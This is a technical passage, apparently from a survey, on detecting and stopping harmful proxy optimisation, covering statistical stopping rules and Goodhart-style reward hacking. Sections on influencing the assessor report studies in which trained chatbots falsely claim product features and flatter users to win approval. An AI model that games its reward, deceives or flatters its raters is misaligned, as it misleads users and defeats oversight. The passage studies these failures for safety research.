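Ratings vary even when true utility has not changed, so detecting a small drop takes many of them. Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and that true utility drops by 0.1 between two checkpoints. The average of n independent ratings has a standard error of 1/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(2/n). To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, people should stop only if the observed drop exceeds 1.645 standard errors. To detect a real drop 80 per cent of the time, the true drop must be 0.842 standard errors larger than that threshold, or 2.487 in total. Setting 0.1 equal to 2.487 × √(2/n) gives about 1,240 ratings at each checkpoint. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the general formula, in which halving the drop quadruples the number of ratings needed.

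With only 100 ratings at each checkpoint, the same test would catch the drop 17 per cent of the time. A rule of stopping whenever the new average is lower than the old one would catch the drop 76 per cent of the time, but it would also stop 24 per cent of the runs in which true utility had risen by 0.1.

The test needs fewer ratings if the two states are compared on the same questions. If the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference halves, and about 620 pairs of ratings are enough. Miller calls this reduction "free", and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends it. However, the figure of 1,240 is correct only if ratings are independent. In one reading test, many questions concern the same passage, and the standard error was three times as large when Miller allowed for this. A test of that kind would need about nine times as many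 questions for the same precision.

Checking often, as advised earlier, limits how far true utility can fall between checks, but it also takes many more ratings when those ratings are noisy. Suppose true utility is falling steadily and the judge compares each state with the one before. If people halve the time between checks, each drop is half as large and takes four times as many ratings to detect. There are also twice as many checks, so the total number of ratings rises eightfold.

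Comparing each state with a fixed checkpoint detects a slow decline better than comparing it with the previous state. If true utility falls by 0.02 between checks, a test with 1,240 ratings per state detects a single step only about one time in eight. After ten checks, the current state is 0.2 below the checkpoint, and the same test almost never misses the difference. People should replace the checkpoint only when they have evidence of an improvement. If they replace it whenever they find no significant decline, each slightly worse state can become the standard for the next, and a long decline can pass every test.

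### Repeated looks

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent applies to a single test. If people run twenty independent tests while true utility stays constant, the chance that a false alarm makes them stop is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Tests that share some of their ratings are not independent, so the chance is usually lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

One correction allows each of the twenty tests a false-alarm rate of only 0.25 per cent. This raises the number of ratings needed per checkpoint from 1,240 to about 2,660, and people must decide in advance how many checks to make.

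A confidence sequence avoids the second restriction. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true average at one time chosen beforehand. A 95 per cent confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each new observation, with a 95 per cent chance that every one of them contains the true average at its time. People can therefore look whenever they like and stop for any reason. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula for observations with a standard deviation of 1 and tails no heavier than those of a bell curve. After t observations, the interval extends on either side of their average by

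1.7 × √[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t],

where α is the permitted chance of error, here 0.05. The double logarithm is the price of unlimited looks, and it grows extremely slowly.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence sequences as an alarm for deployed models. The following test is a simplified version, adapted to chill optimisation.

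1. Save a checkpoint and choose a tolerance ε, the largest decline that people are willing to ignore.
2. At each check, have raters score the checkpoint and the current state on the same questions. Record the checkpoint's rating minus the current state's rating for each question.
3. Average all the differences collected since the test began, and calculate the width of the interval from the formula.
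4. If the whole interval lies above ε, stop the optimiser.
5. Otherwise let the optimiser continue, and add the next batch of differences at the next check.

If the average decline since the start never exceeds ε, the chance of ever stopping is at most 5 per cent, however many times people check. This guarantee requires wider intervals than ordinary ones, at ±0.130 instead of ±0.062 after 1,000 observations and ±0.042 instead of ±0.020 after 10,000. Howard and colleagues also give versions that need a computer to calculate but are at most twice as wide as ordinary intervals.

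With a correlation of 0.5 between the paired ratings, the differences have a standard deviation of 1 and the formula applies directly. If true utility is 0.1 below its level at the checkpoint from the start and ε is 0, the interval becomes narrow enough to detect the drop after roughly 1,700 pairs in total across all checks. Twenty separately corrected tests would need about 1,330 pairs each.

Pooling the checks can hide a recent fall. Suppose the current state was better than the checkpoint by 0.5 for the first 1,000 pairs and has been worse by 0.1 since then. The average difference takes another 5,000 pairs to return to zero. The natural response is to save the improved state as the new checkpoint and begin a new test. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more thorough version, which starts a new test at every step and raises the alarm when any of them does. This guarantees that the average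 time until a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the error rate of each test, but it no longer limits the chance of ever having one. An error rate of 0.1 per cent, for example, gives an average of at least 1,000 steps.

Cheap automatic ratings can also reduce the number of human ratings needed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a sequential test. Suppose an automatic judge gives 10,000 answers an average of 7.2. People then rate a different random sample of 300 answers, and their average is 6.6, while the automatic judge's average for the same sample is 7.3. The automatic ratings are 0.7 too high on average, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 6.5. This estimate has no systematic error, however inaccurate the automatic judge is. If both kinds of rating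 have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, and automatic ratings are plentiful, the method needs about 60 per cent fewer human ratings. Below a correlation of 0.5, the full correction adds more noise than it removes, so the method includes a weight that can reduce the influence of the automatic ratings.

The correction to an automatic judge's scores has to come from fresh human ratings at every check, because optimisation can widen the gap between the two. A judge that scored outputs 0.7 too high last month may score them 2 too high this month.

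### Delay

More ratings do not help if the harm has not appeared yet. Pupils who miss science lessons at age nine may do well in every test that year but struggle at fourteen. If harm takes a time D to become visible, the judge is in effect assessing the state as it was D ago. The bound on the fall between checks then grows from L·v·h to L·v·(h + D). In the two-feature example with quarterly checks, a delay of one year raises it from 0.42 to about 2.1. Returning to the latest checkpoint is no longer safe either, because it may contain harm that nobody has noticed. The judge has fully assessed only the checkpoints older than D.

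In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a much shorter delay. They had 200 people shop in a simulated store with the help of a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to learn from the chatbot which products met it. The researchers had trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after a conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model stood in for the human raters during training. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product and, for buying a suitable one, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

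| Average result in the human study | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings showed no meaningful difference between the two chatbots, although one left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. Waiting until the customer had opened the box would have been enough to detect this harm. For a school, the wait may be years, and people then have to choose between slowing the optimiser and accepting that some harm will go unnoticed until it is too late to avoid.

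### Temporary dips

A stopping rule can correctly detect that true utility is falling and still end the run too early, because the fall may be temporary. Suppose true utility at four successive checks would be 4, 5, 4.8 and 7. A rule that stops at the first decline ends the run at the third check and returns to the checkpoint with utility 5, so the run never reaches 7.

In machine learning, a "patience" rule specifies how long to wait before stopping. It counts the checks since the best version so far and stops the run only when the count reaches a fixed number p. With p = 2, the check at 4.8 brings the count to one. The next check finds a new best state at 7, which resets the count to zero, so the run continues.

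Patience is harmful if the decline turns out to be permanent. On the path 4, 5, 4.8, 4.5, the same rule stops at 4.5 and returns to 5, one interval later than necessary. Each additional check of patience lets true utility fall by up to another L·v·h before the return. When engineers train a neural network, the delay mostly wastes computing time because nobody uses the intermediate versions, but with a school timetable, pupils have to live through every extra term of a bad one.

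No value of p works for all paths. With p = 2, the rule stops the path 4, 5, 4.8, 4.8, 7 just before it rises to 7, and people rarely know beforehand how long a dip will last. They can limit the damage by adding a floor and stopping as soon as utility falls below it, whatever the count. An older checkpoint can serve as the floor, so the judge still only needs to know which of two states is better. In this example, people could continue at 4.8, which is better than the 4 they started with, but would stop at 3.9.

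Many apparent dips are only noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tracked language models with a billion parameters over the last 30 checkpoints of training. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. They found that averaging the results of several checkpoints made comparisons between models more reliable. In a stopping rule, averaging delays the detection of a real decline, much as patience does, because good results from before the decline stay in the average for a while.

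### How the assessment becomes a proxy

Saving the best checkpoint introduces a further error, because the highest score is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose twenty checkpoints have the same true utility and each receives 100 ratings with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the twenty mean ratings will be about 0.19 too high on average. If the next checkpoint is compared with that score, it has a 20 in 21 chance of looking worse, even if its true utility is the same. A patience rule would then probably end the run for no reason. The remedy is to collect new ratings for the chosen checkpoint before relying on its score.

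People need new test questions as well as new ratings. If they reuse the same questions, then each time they adjust the proxy in response to the results, they tend to keep changes that happen to suit those questions. After many rounds, the scores show how well the system does on this test but are much weaker evidence of how well it does elsewhere. This can happen even if the optimiser never sees the test, because the people adjusting the proxy are optimising for it.

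*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a formal remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout. It divides the data into a training set that anyone can read and a holdout set that only the algorithm can read. When someone asks for an average, such as the accuracy of a new version, the algorithm calculates it on both sets. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the algorithm returns the training answer, which reveals very little about the holdout set. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget B, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

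The noise limits how much any single item in the holdout set can influence the answers. Replacing one of the n items changes the probability of any series of answers by at most a factor of e^(2B/σn), where B is the budget and σ is the noise level. A holdout set twice as large therefore allows twice the budget with the same protection.

Chill optimisation needs less information than Thresholdout provides, because the judge only has to say whether to continue. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a test that gives only yes-or-no answers. A stopping rule reveals even less than a series of such answers normally would. A run with twenty checks has only 21 possible outcomes (a stop at one of the checks, or no stop), whereas twenty unrestricted yes-or-no answers have more than a million. This leaves people little information to fit their next proxy to.

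This protection disappears if people look at the details. After a stop, they have good reason to look, because they need a better proxy and the quickest way to find one is to see which questions went badly. They should therefore keep a separate set of questions for diagnosis or, before the next round, replace the questions they have examined.

### Influence on the assessor

All the statistical remedies above assume that the judge's errors are independent of what the optimiser does. If the optimiser changes the judge's opinion, more ratings only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

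In the two-feature example, suppose that happy people are easier to please, so that each unit of happiness x adds three extra points to the judge's overall verdict. The verdict is then 4x + y, while true utility is still x + y. Starting from (3, 3) with x as the proxy, true utility peaks at 6.585 when the state reaches the frontier, but the verdict keeps rising until (4, 2). By the time the judge stops the run, true utility has fallen back to 6, its starting value. If each unit of happiness adds 18 or more extra points, the verdict never falls and the run continues to the corner, where true utility is 4.25.

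Similarly, in the shopping experiments, Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate ratings from simulated customers, and the ratings rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. A rule that waited for ratings to fall would never have stopped the training. A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), found that when such a chatbot had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9 per cent of cases before training and 84.5 per cent afterwards. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. The chatbot had become less likely to report the facts, although tests of the probabilities it assigned to different answers suggested that it had not become much more confused about them.

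These chatbots used small models from 2023 and 2024, but people also prefer agreeable answers from newer ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy questions or revise emails with one of the versions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6 per cent, and the most flattering version 8.7 per cent. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) similarly found that people rated flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than answers without flattery.

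Low approval does not prove that an assistant is more useful. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on different questions from the ones their participants discussed, and found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that advice from a measurably sycophantic model still made people's answers more accurate on average. So an optimiser can gain approval without doing harm. But approval may look much the same whether or not there is harm, which is a problem for a stopping rule.

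A judge who sees results is harder to mislead than one who hears only the optimiser's account of them. For this reason, raters of the second chatbot in the shopping study learned a simulated outcome before giving a rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even if the simulation comes from the chatbot's own model of the world and contains mistakes. As long as the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot gains nothing by making the product sound better than it is. They add that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages, as in a child's education.

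## Stopping in advance with a bound on the proxy's error

An optimiser that can influence the judge can also delay the stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule that avoids this by calculating the stopping point from the proxy itself, without a judge during the run or any observations of true utility. Someone must instead specify beforehand how wrong the proxy could be, as a maximum angle between the proxy and the true objective. The rule relies on that bound being correct, rather than on a judge being right during the run, as chill optimisation does.

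### Policies as points in a polytope

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by rewarding what it does. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states and takes one of finitely many actions. The state and action determine a numerical reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t.

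This setting has two reward functions, a true reward R_0 that nobody can observe and a proxy reward R_1. A policy's true utility is its expected discounted total of R_0, and its proxy utility is the same total for R_1.

Both totals depend on the policy in a complicated way, because a different action in one state also changes which states come later. Karwowski and colleagues avoid this by describing each policy by its occupancy measure η. For every pair of a state s and an action a, this is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes that action in that state:

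η(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

A policy's utility is the sum of the entries of η, each multiplied by the reward for that pair. Utility is therefore linear in η, so a move of a given length and direction changes utility by the same amount wherever the move starts.

The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, like a polygon but usually with many more dimensions. The policies at its corners never choose at random. Its faces exist because probabilities can't be negative, so a policy reaches a face when its probability of taking some action in some state falls to zero.

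The polytope lies in a flat subspace, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one. Any part of a reward vector that points out of this subspace adds the same amount to every policy's utility, so Karwowski and colleagues remove it by projection. They measure the distance between two rewards by the angle between the projected vectors. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. At 90 degrees, moving in the direction of one reward doesn't change utility under the other.

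### Why true utility turns down

For example, suppose the agent makes a single choice between three actions, A, B and C. The occupancy measure is then the list of their three probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle. The proxy rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and −3 for C, and the true rewards are 1, 2 and −3. C is worst under both, but the order of A and B is reversed. The angle between the two reward vectors is 21.8 degrees.

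The optimiser follows the path of steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the middle, where both utilities are 0. No face is in the way, so the fastest direction is that of the proxy reward, and the optimiser takes probability from C and gives two thirds of it to A and one third to B. True utility also rises, as it must when the angle is below 90 degrees. C runs out of probability at (5/9, 4/9, 0), where proxy utility is 1.56 and true utility is 1.44.

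The path turns here because the only way left to raise the proxy is to shift probability from B to A, and every such shift lowers true utility. When the agent always chooses A, the proxy is at its maximum of 2 and true utility has fallen to 1.

Larger problems have many faces, and the path may turn many times. The first turn corresponds to reaching the frontier in the two-feature example. True utility doesn't have to fall after a turn, but the risk grows. This is because the proxy's slope (its gain per unit of distance) never increases along a path of steepest ascent, so later stretches point less and less in the direction of the proxy reward.

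### The rule

Theorem 1 of the paper compares any two policies, π and π′. Write J_1 for proxy utility, η and η′ for the two occupancy measures, and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector, with R_1 already projected. Some true reward within an angle θ of the proxy makes π′ worse than π if and only if

(J_1(π′) − J_1(π)) / ‖η′ − η‖ < sin θ · ‖R_1‖.

The left side is the proxy's slope over the move from π to π′. On the right, ‖R_1‖ is the steepest slope in any direction.

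To prove this, let α be the angle between the move and the proxy reward, so that the slope is ‖R_1‖ cos α. If the true reward is within θ of the proxy, its angle to the move is at most α + θ, with equality when the true reward tilts directly away from the move. A move lowers true utility when its angle to the true reward exceeds 90°. So harm is possible when α + θ > 90°, which is the same as cos α < sin θ.

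As a corollary, the optimiser should stop before the first step whose slope is less than sin θ times the steepest possible slope. This threshold is 17 per cent of the steepest slope when θ is 10 degrees, 50 per cent at 30 degrees and 87 per cent at 60 degrees.

With steepest ascent, the full procedure is:

1. Choose θ, an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.
2. Start from a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability, and calculate its occupancy measure.
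3. Find the direction within the polytope that raises the proxy fastest. If no direction raises it, stop.
4. If the slope in that direction is less than sin θ · ‖R_1‖, stop and keep the present policy.
5. Otherwise move in that direction as far as the polytope allows, and return to step 3.

The pseudocode in both the 2023 version and the conference version (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) reverses the comparison in step 4. Taken literally, it would end every run before the first move, when the slope is steepest. The steps above follow the corollary instead.

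In the three-action case, the steepest slope is √14, or about 3.74. The slope along the edge from B to A is only 0.71, 19 per cent of the steepest. With θ at 21.8 degrees, the threshold is 37 per cent, so the rule stops the run at the turn and true utility stays at 1.44.

### What the rule guarantees

No step before the stop can lower true utility, whichever reward within θ is the true one. The next step would lower it for at least one of those rewards, so the bound alone cannot rule out a decline beyond the stopping point.

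For runs whose slope never increases, the corollary makes a stronger claim, that the stopping point has the highest worst-case true utility of any policy on the path. A policy's worst-case utility is the lowest it could have under any true reward within θ, with all the rewards scaled to the same length. In the three-action case, it is 1.44 at the turn and 1 at the end. Theorem 1 alone doesn't prove the general claim, because a further step might lower utility under one possible reward while raising it under the reward that is currently the worst.

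A policy that is not on the path may do better still. Karwowski and colleagues therefore also derive an objective for finding the best worst case among all policies. They split the projected occupancy measure into a part parallel to the proxy reward, of length η_∥, and a part perpendicular to it, of length η_⊥. With the proxy scaled to length 1, the policy to look for maximises

η_∥ − tan θ · η_⊥.

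Sideways movement adds nothing to the proxy and could lower true utility, so the formula penalises it, and the penalty is larger for a worse proxy. At 45 degrees, a unit of sideways movement cancels a unit of progress. Every local maximum of this objective is also a global one, so an optimiser cannot get stuck on a lower peak. In the three-action case, the best policy under this objective is again (5/9, 4/9, 0).

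Stopping early can leave true utility well below its maximum, and the paper gives a limit on this shortfall, or regret. If both rewards have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, the shortfall is at most

D − d · cos θ,

where D is the greatest distance between any two points of the polytope and d is the distance from the starting policy to the final one. The reasoning is that true utility cannot vary by more than D and that the run has already gained d · cos θ. In the three-action case the limit comes to 1.03 at the stopping point, where the actual shortfall is 0.15.

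The limit is loose, and it can also fail once the run turns. The run is certain to gain d · cos θ only on the first stretch, where it moves parallel to the proxy reward. After a turn it may gain less or even lose. Suppose an agent faces one kind of decision in 1 per cent of cases and another in 99 per cent. The proxy reward depends almost entirely on the rare decision but very slightly favours the wrong option in the common one, and the true reward is 60 degrees away. A run to the end has a shortfall of 1.21, although the formula allows only 1.05. The stopping rule would have ended this run at the first turn, so the rule isn't affected.

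### The experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such declines are in small artificial environments. Some were square grids on which the agent moves from cell to cell, including a variant where it has to reach a corner without slipping off a cliff. Others were trees of successive choices, and the rest had random transitions between up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward.

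They then used two training methods to train policies on each proxy at 27 levels of optimisation pressure, from nearly random behaviour to nearly perfect pursuit of the proxy. They used this series of policies in place of the path of steepest ascent, which would take too much computation to calculate exactly.

In 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 cases, true utility was lower at full optimisation pressure than at some earlier point. This figure counts drops of any size, and most were small. It depends on the mixture of environments and on the random rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger drops that began earlier, though in a separate set of random environments distance explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in the size of the drop. The number of states made no significant difference.

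True utility never declined in any run that used the stopping rule. The theorem predicts this, so the result mainly confirms that the rule still works when the path only approximates steepest ascent. The rule was also given the actual angle between the two rewards, which only an experimenter who wrote both can know.

Stopping lost a lot of true utility. The table shows the percentage lost for the two training methods. Boltzmann rationality makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its value, and maximal causal entropy gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly.

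| Environment | Mean loss, Boltzmann | Mean loss, entropy | Median loss, Boltzmann | Median loss, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44 | 44 | 42 | 44 |
| Grid with a penalty for leaving a path | 41 | 41 | 37 | 36 |
| Grid with random rewards | 31 | 29 | 22 | 21 |
| Tree | 21 | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| Random transitions | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average loss over all the runs was about 26 per cent. With random transitions the average was 10 per cent, which came from a minority of runs with large losses, while half the runs lost almost nothing. Some losses were negative, down to −62 per cent, meaning that stopping left the agent with more true utility. These figures exclude 320 results because of numerical errors.

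Among the runs that would have had a decline, stopping helped when the decline was large. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line through these cases, and it crosses zero net gain at a drop of about 0.21, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. For smaller drops, stopping typically lost more than it saved. The cases scatter widely around the line, so 0.21 is only a rough guide. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the method suits situations where avoiding a decline matters more than performing well.

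### Why caution costs so much

The rule has to protect against every true reward within θ, even though the next step may not lower true utility for most of them. In the three-action case, suppose the true rewards are instead 3, 0 and −3, which is 19.1 degrees from the proxy and so also within the bound. True utility is then 1.67 at the turn and 3 at the end, so stopping at the turn forgoes a gain of 1.33 to avoid a loss of 0.44 that would not have happened. If all directions within 21.8 degrees of the proxy were equally likely, continuing past the turn would raise true utility in three cases out of four.

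The worst case becomes much rarer as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose θ is 30 degrees and the next step has 42 per cent of the steepest slope, which is just low enough to stop the run. Among true rewards exactly 30 degrees from the proxy, this step lowers true utility for half in two dimensions, a fifth in three and practically none in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the step. A ten-by-ten grid with five actions has about 400 dimensions.

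The rule looks far too cautious in this calculation, which assumes that the proxy's errors point in random directions. Real proxies often have systematic errors. When a school district leaves science out of its target, science competes for the same hours as the tested subjects, so optimising the target pushes in the direction where the proxy is wrong. The experiments used random rewards, so they probably understate how well the rule would handle systematic omissions. The paper didn't test such omissions, so how much better the rule would do is unknown.

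The rule also loses utility by rejecting local improvements. If the proxy reward is spread evenly over all state-action pairs, a change in behaviour that affects only a fraction f of them has at most √f times the steepest slope. At 30 degrees, the rule therefore rejects every change confined to less than a quarter of the pairs, however useful. Early in training, a policy can improve almost everywhere at once, but later improvements usually concern a few situations, such as how to get past one obstacle. A rule based on slope will tend to stop training before the agent learns them.

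### When the bound or the optimiser is wrong

The guarantee no longer holds if θ is smaller than the real angle. In the three-action case, a bound of 10 degrees gives a threshold of 17 per cent. The slope along the edge is 19 per cent, so the run continues to the end and true utility drops to 1, as it would with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues accept that, in the worst case, stopping with an incorrect bound may be no better than unrestricted optimisation.

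A bound that is too large is safe but gives up some true reward. Suppose the proxy is within 5 degrees of the true reward, but people set θ to 20 degrees to be careful. The rule then stops at the turn, although every reward within 5 degrees of the proxy would have kept rising.

With an irregular optimiser, the slope may also fall below the threshold temporarily and then recover. The rule stops at the first low value and misses any later gains. True utility still cannot have declined, because Theorem 1 holds for any two policies, whatever path connects them. This matters in practice because neural network training adjusts the network's parameters rather than following steepest ascent through occupancy measures, and nothing ensures that the slope decreases steadily.

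The method fails dangerously in only one way, but that failure is hard to rule out because doing so requires knowing the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which nobody can observe. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount and quality of the data behind a learned proxy, or from expensive expert assessments of true reward. The second option again requires a judge, who must now supply numbers instead of only saying whether things are getting better or worse. For large problems, occupancy measures must also be estimated from samples of the agent's behaviour, which Karwowski and colleagues warn may be resource-intensive and noisy.

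### Proxies that fail only in new conditions

Another objection is that the approach misdescribes Goodhart's law. If a proxy is never more than ε away from true utility, maximising it does little harm. The proxy is at most ε too low for the best option and at most ε too high for the one the optimiser picks, so true utility ends within 2ε of its maximum. In the best-known failures, the proxy was roughly right under ordinary conditions and completely wrong under new ones, rather than slightly wrong everywhere. In an often-told story, the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead snakes, and the number of dead snakes was a fair measure of success until people began to farm snakes. On this view, the problem is that the proxy fails to generalise, and assuming a bound on its error rules out that failure from the start.

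The angle already accounts for the new conditions, because it gives equal weight to all pairs of states and actions, whether or not anyone has visited them. Suppose the proxy and the true reward each assign +1 or −1 to each of 100 pairs. They agree on the 90 that occur in ordinary conditions and have opposite signs on the other ten. Leaving aside the projection, the cosine of the angle between them is (90 − 10)/100, or 0.8, which gives an angle of about 37 degrees. The proxy is therefore not close to the true reward in the sense that the theorem requires, and the rule would stop any run whose slope fell below 60 per cent of the steepest.

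The rule can also work when two rewards agree on an enormous number of irrelevant pairs and differ on the few that matter, even though the angle between them is then misleadingly small. If ten of 10,000 pairs have opposite signs, the angle is only 3.6 degrees and the threshold is about 6 per cent of the steepest slope. A change confined to those ten pairs has at most 3 per cent of the steepest slope, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops before making it.

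The theorem therefore still holds despite the objection, but choosing θ is no easier. Someone who compares the two rewards only on the 90 ordinary pairs will find an angle of zero and conclude that the run never needs to stop, just as the authorities had no data on snake farms before the first one appeared. The objection is correct that the dangerous part of the error is the part people haven't seen, and no calculation with θ can make up for a value that leaves it out. The method is more promising where people can keep re-estimating the angle as the agent's behaviour changes, and an appendix to the paper sketches a procedure that also improves the proxy.

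### Bounds that depend on where the policy goes

Later work measures the error over behaviour that people have observed. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume a known correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the state-action pairs visited by a familiar reference policy. They then train a new policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward with that correlation.

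The worst-case objective of Liu and colleagues is closely related to the formula that Karwowski and colleagues found. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, once each has an average of zero and each pair is weighted by how often it occurs. Replacing r with cos θ turns the objective into progress on the proxy minus tan θ times the sideways movement, which is the same formula. But the two papers measure distance differently, and Liu and colleagues count an increase in something unusual as a larger distance. If a pair makes up 0.1 per cent of the reference policy's visits, raising its share by 0.9 percentage points adds 500 times as much to the squared distance as the same increase for a pair that makes up half the visits.

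This gives some protection against failures of generalisation, since going where the reference policy rarely went is worthwhile only if it earns a lot of proxy reward. But the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be where the reference policy never went. Liu and colleagues' guarantee therefore applies only to policies that stay within the pairs the reference policy visited.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and the training of a language model. It had better worst-case reward than an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy, which isn't surprising because the new method optimises worst-case reward. True reward was roughly similar for the two methods. The worst-case score excludes episodes in which policies strayed into unfamiliar pairs, so it doesn't cover the kind of failure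 in the snake story. Liu and colleagues reported separately how often policies strayed in this way.

Choosing r is as hard as choosing θ, and Liu and colleagues say that no principled method for it exists. They trained policies with several values of r and kept the value with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring, which correspond to angles of about 73 and 26 degrees. If real proxies are 73 degrees from the true objective, a slope threshold like the one in Theorem 1 would stop a run once the slope fell below 95 per cent of the steepest slope, which would usually happen at the first real turn.

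A bound can also allow for errors that grow as the policy changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) assumes that the gap between proxy and true reward is at most ε(d) for any policy at distance d from a baseline, where ε never decreases. True utility is then at least the proxy's value minus ε(d), which suggests stopping when the permitted error begins to grow faster than the proxy. For example, suppose the proxy rises by 1 per unit of distance and ε(d) is d²/4. The guaranteed true utility is then d − d²/4, which peaks at a distance of 2 and returns to its starting value at 4.

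This describes the snake bounty better than a single number for all behaviour, but people still have to know how quickly the error can grow for behaviour they haven't seen. The paper notes that the assumption is useful only if the bound is informative at the distances in question. It also cautions that the bound limits the error without predicting it, since a policy can move a long way without entering the regions where the proxy is wrong.

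*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops a run when a detector finds signs that the model is exploiting the proxy, without using a prior bound. In tests with Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter language model, stopping on this signal greatly improved the results of an ordinary reward model. It also worked better than the usual precaution of penalising the model throughout training for moving away from its starting point, which restricts harmless changes as well as harmful ones. However, the improvement was measured by GPT-4's ratings of the answers.

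## Optimal proxy change: choosing features by their sensitivity

Karwowski and colleagues keep one proxy and calculate when to stop optimising it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead let people replace the proxy at regular intervals, before it has done any harm. They argue that this can reach the best feasible state, provided that people know which features should get more resources and which can do with fewer, and that the robot leaves all other features alone. Their proof omits some conditions, and when these don't hold, the process can stall before it reaches the best state.

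### The interactive model

This section uses the feature model with a clock. The human can name only a limited number of features at once, fewer than n. The following happens at the start and again after every interval of length h.

1. The human looks at how the state has changed so far and either gives the robot a proxy or switches it off.
2. A robot that is off leaves the state as it is. A robot with a proxy raises it along a path of feasible states that would lead to the proxy's maximum if the human never intervened again.
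3. If the human repeats the previous proxy, the robot continues on the path it was already following.

Here the human may change the proxy at every check, whereas in chill optimisation the judge waits for a decline before changing it. If the human always chooses the same proxy, the setup reduces to the original model.

Under Proposition 3, described earlier, the human cannot guarantee any gain against the worst possible robot and should switch it off at once. Checking more often doesn't help, because for any interval some robot is fast enough to ruin an unmentioned feature before the next check. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, remarked that a robot that can move arbitrarily far in one step is basically the same as one with no human interaction.

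### Sensitivity

To guarantee more than zero, the human has to know where resources do the most good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by the sensitivity of a feature i,

σ_i = (∂u/∂s_i) / (∂c/∂s_i).

The numerator is the gain in true utility from a small increase in the feature, and the denominator is the amount of resource that increase requires. Their ratio is the gain in true utility per unit of resource used on the feature.

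Suppose the content-recommendation system, with its limit of 100 on the sum of squares, starts with advertising revenue at 2, quality of engagement at 4, and diversity and community well-being both at 6, so that u is 18. One more unit of any feature adds 1 to u and uses about 2s_i of the resource, so its sensitivity σ_i is 1/(2s_i). At (2, 4, 6, 6) the sensitivities are 0.25, 0.125, 0.083 and 0.083. Moving a small amount of resource from diversity to revenue therefore adds about three times as much to u as it removes. At the best state, (5, 5, 5, 5), every sensitivity is 0.1 and no such move gains anything. Similarly, a school has divided its week well when one more hour of science would be worth as much as one more hour of maths.

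### Naming the most sensitive features

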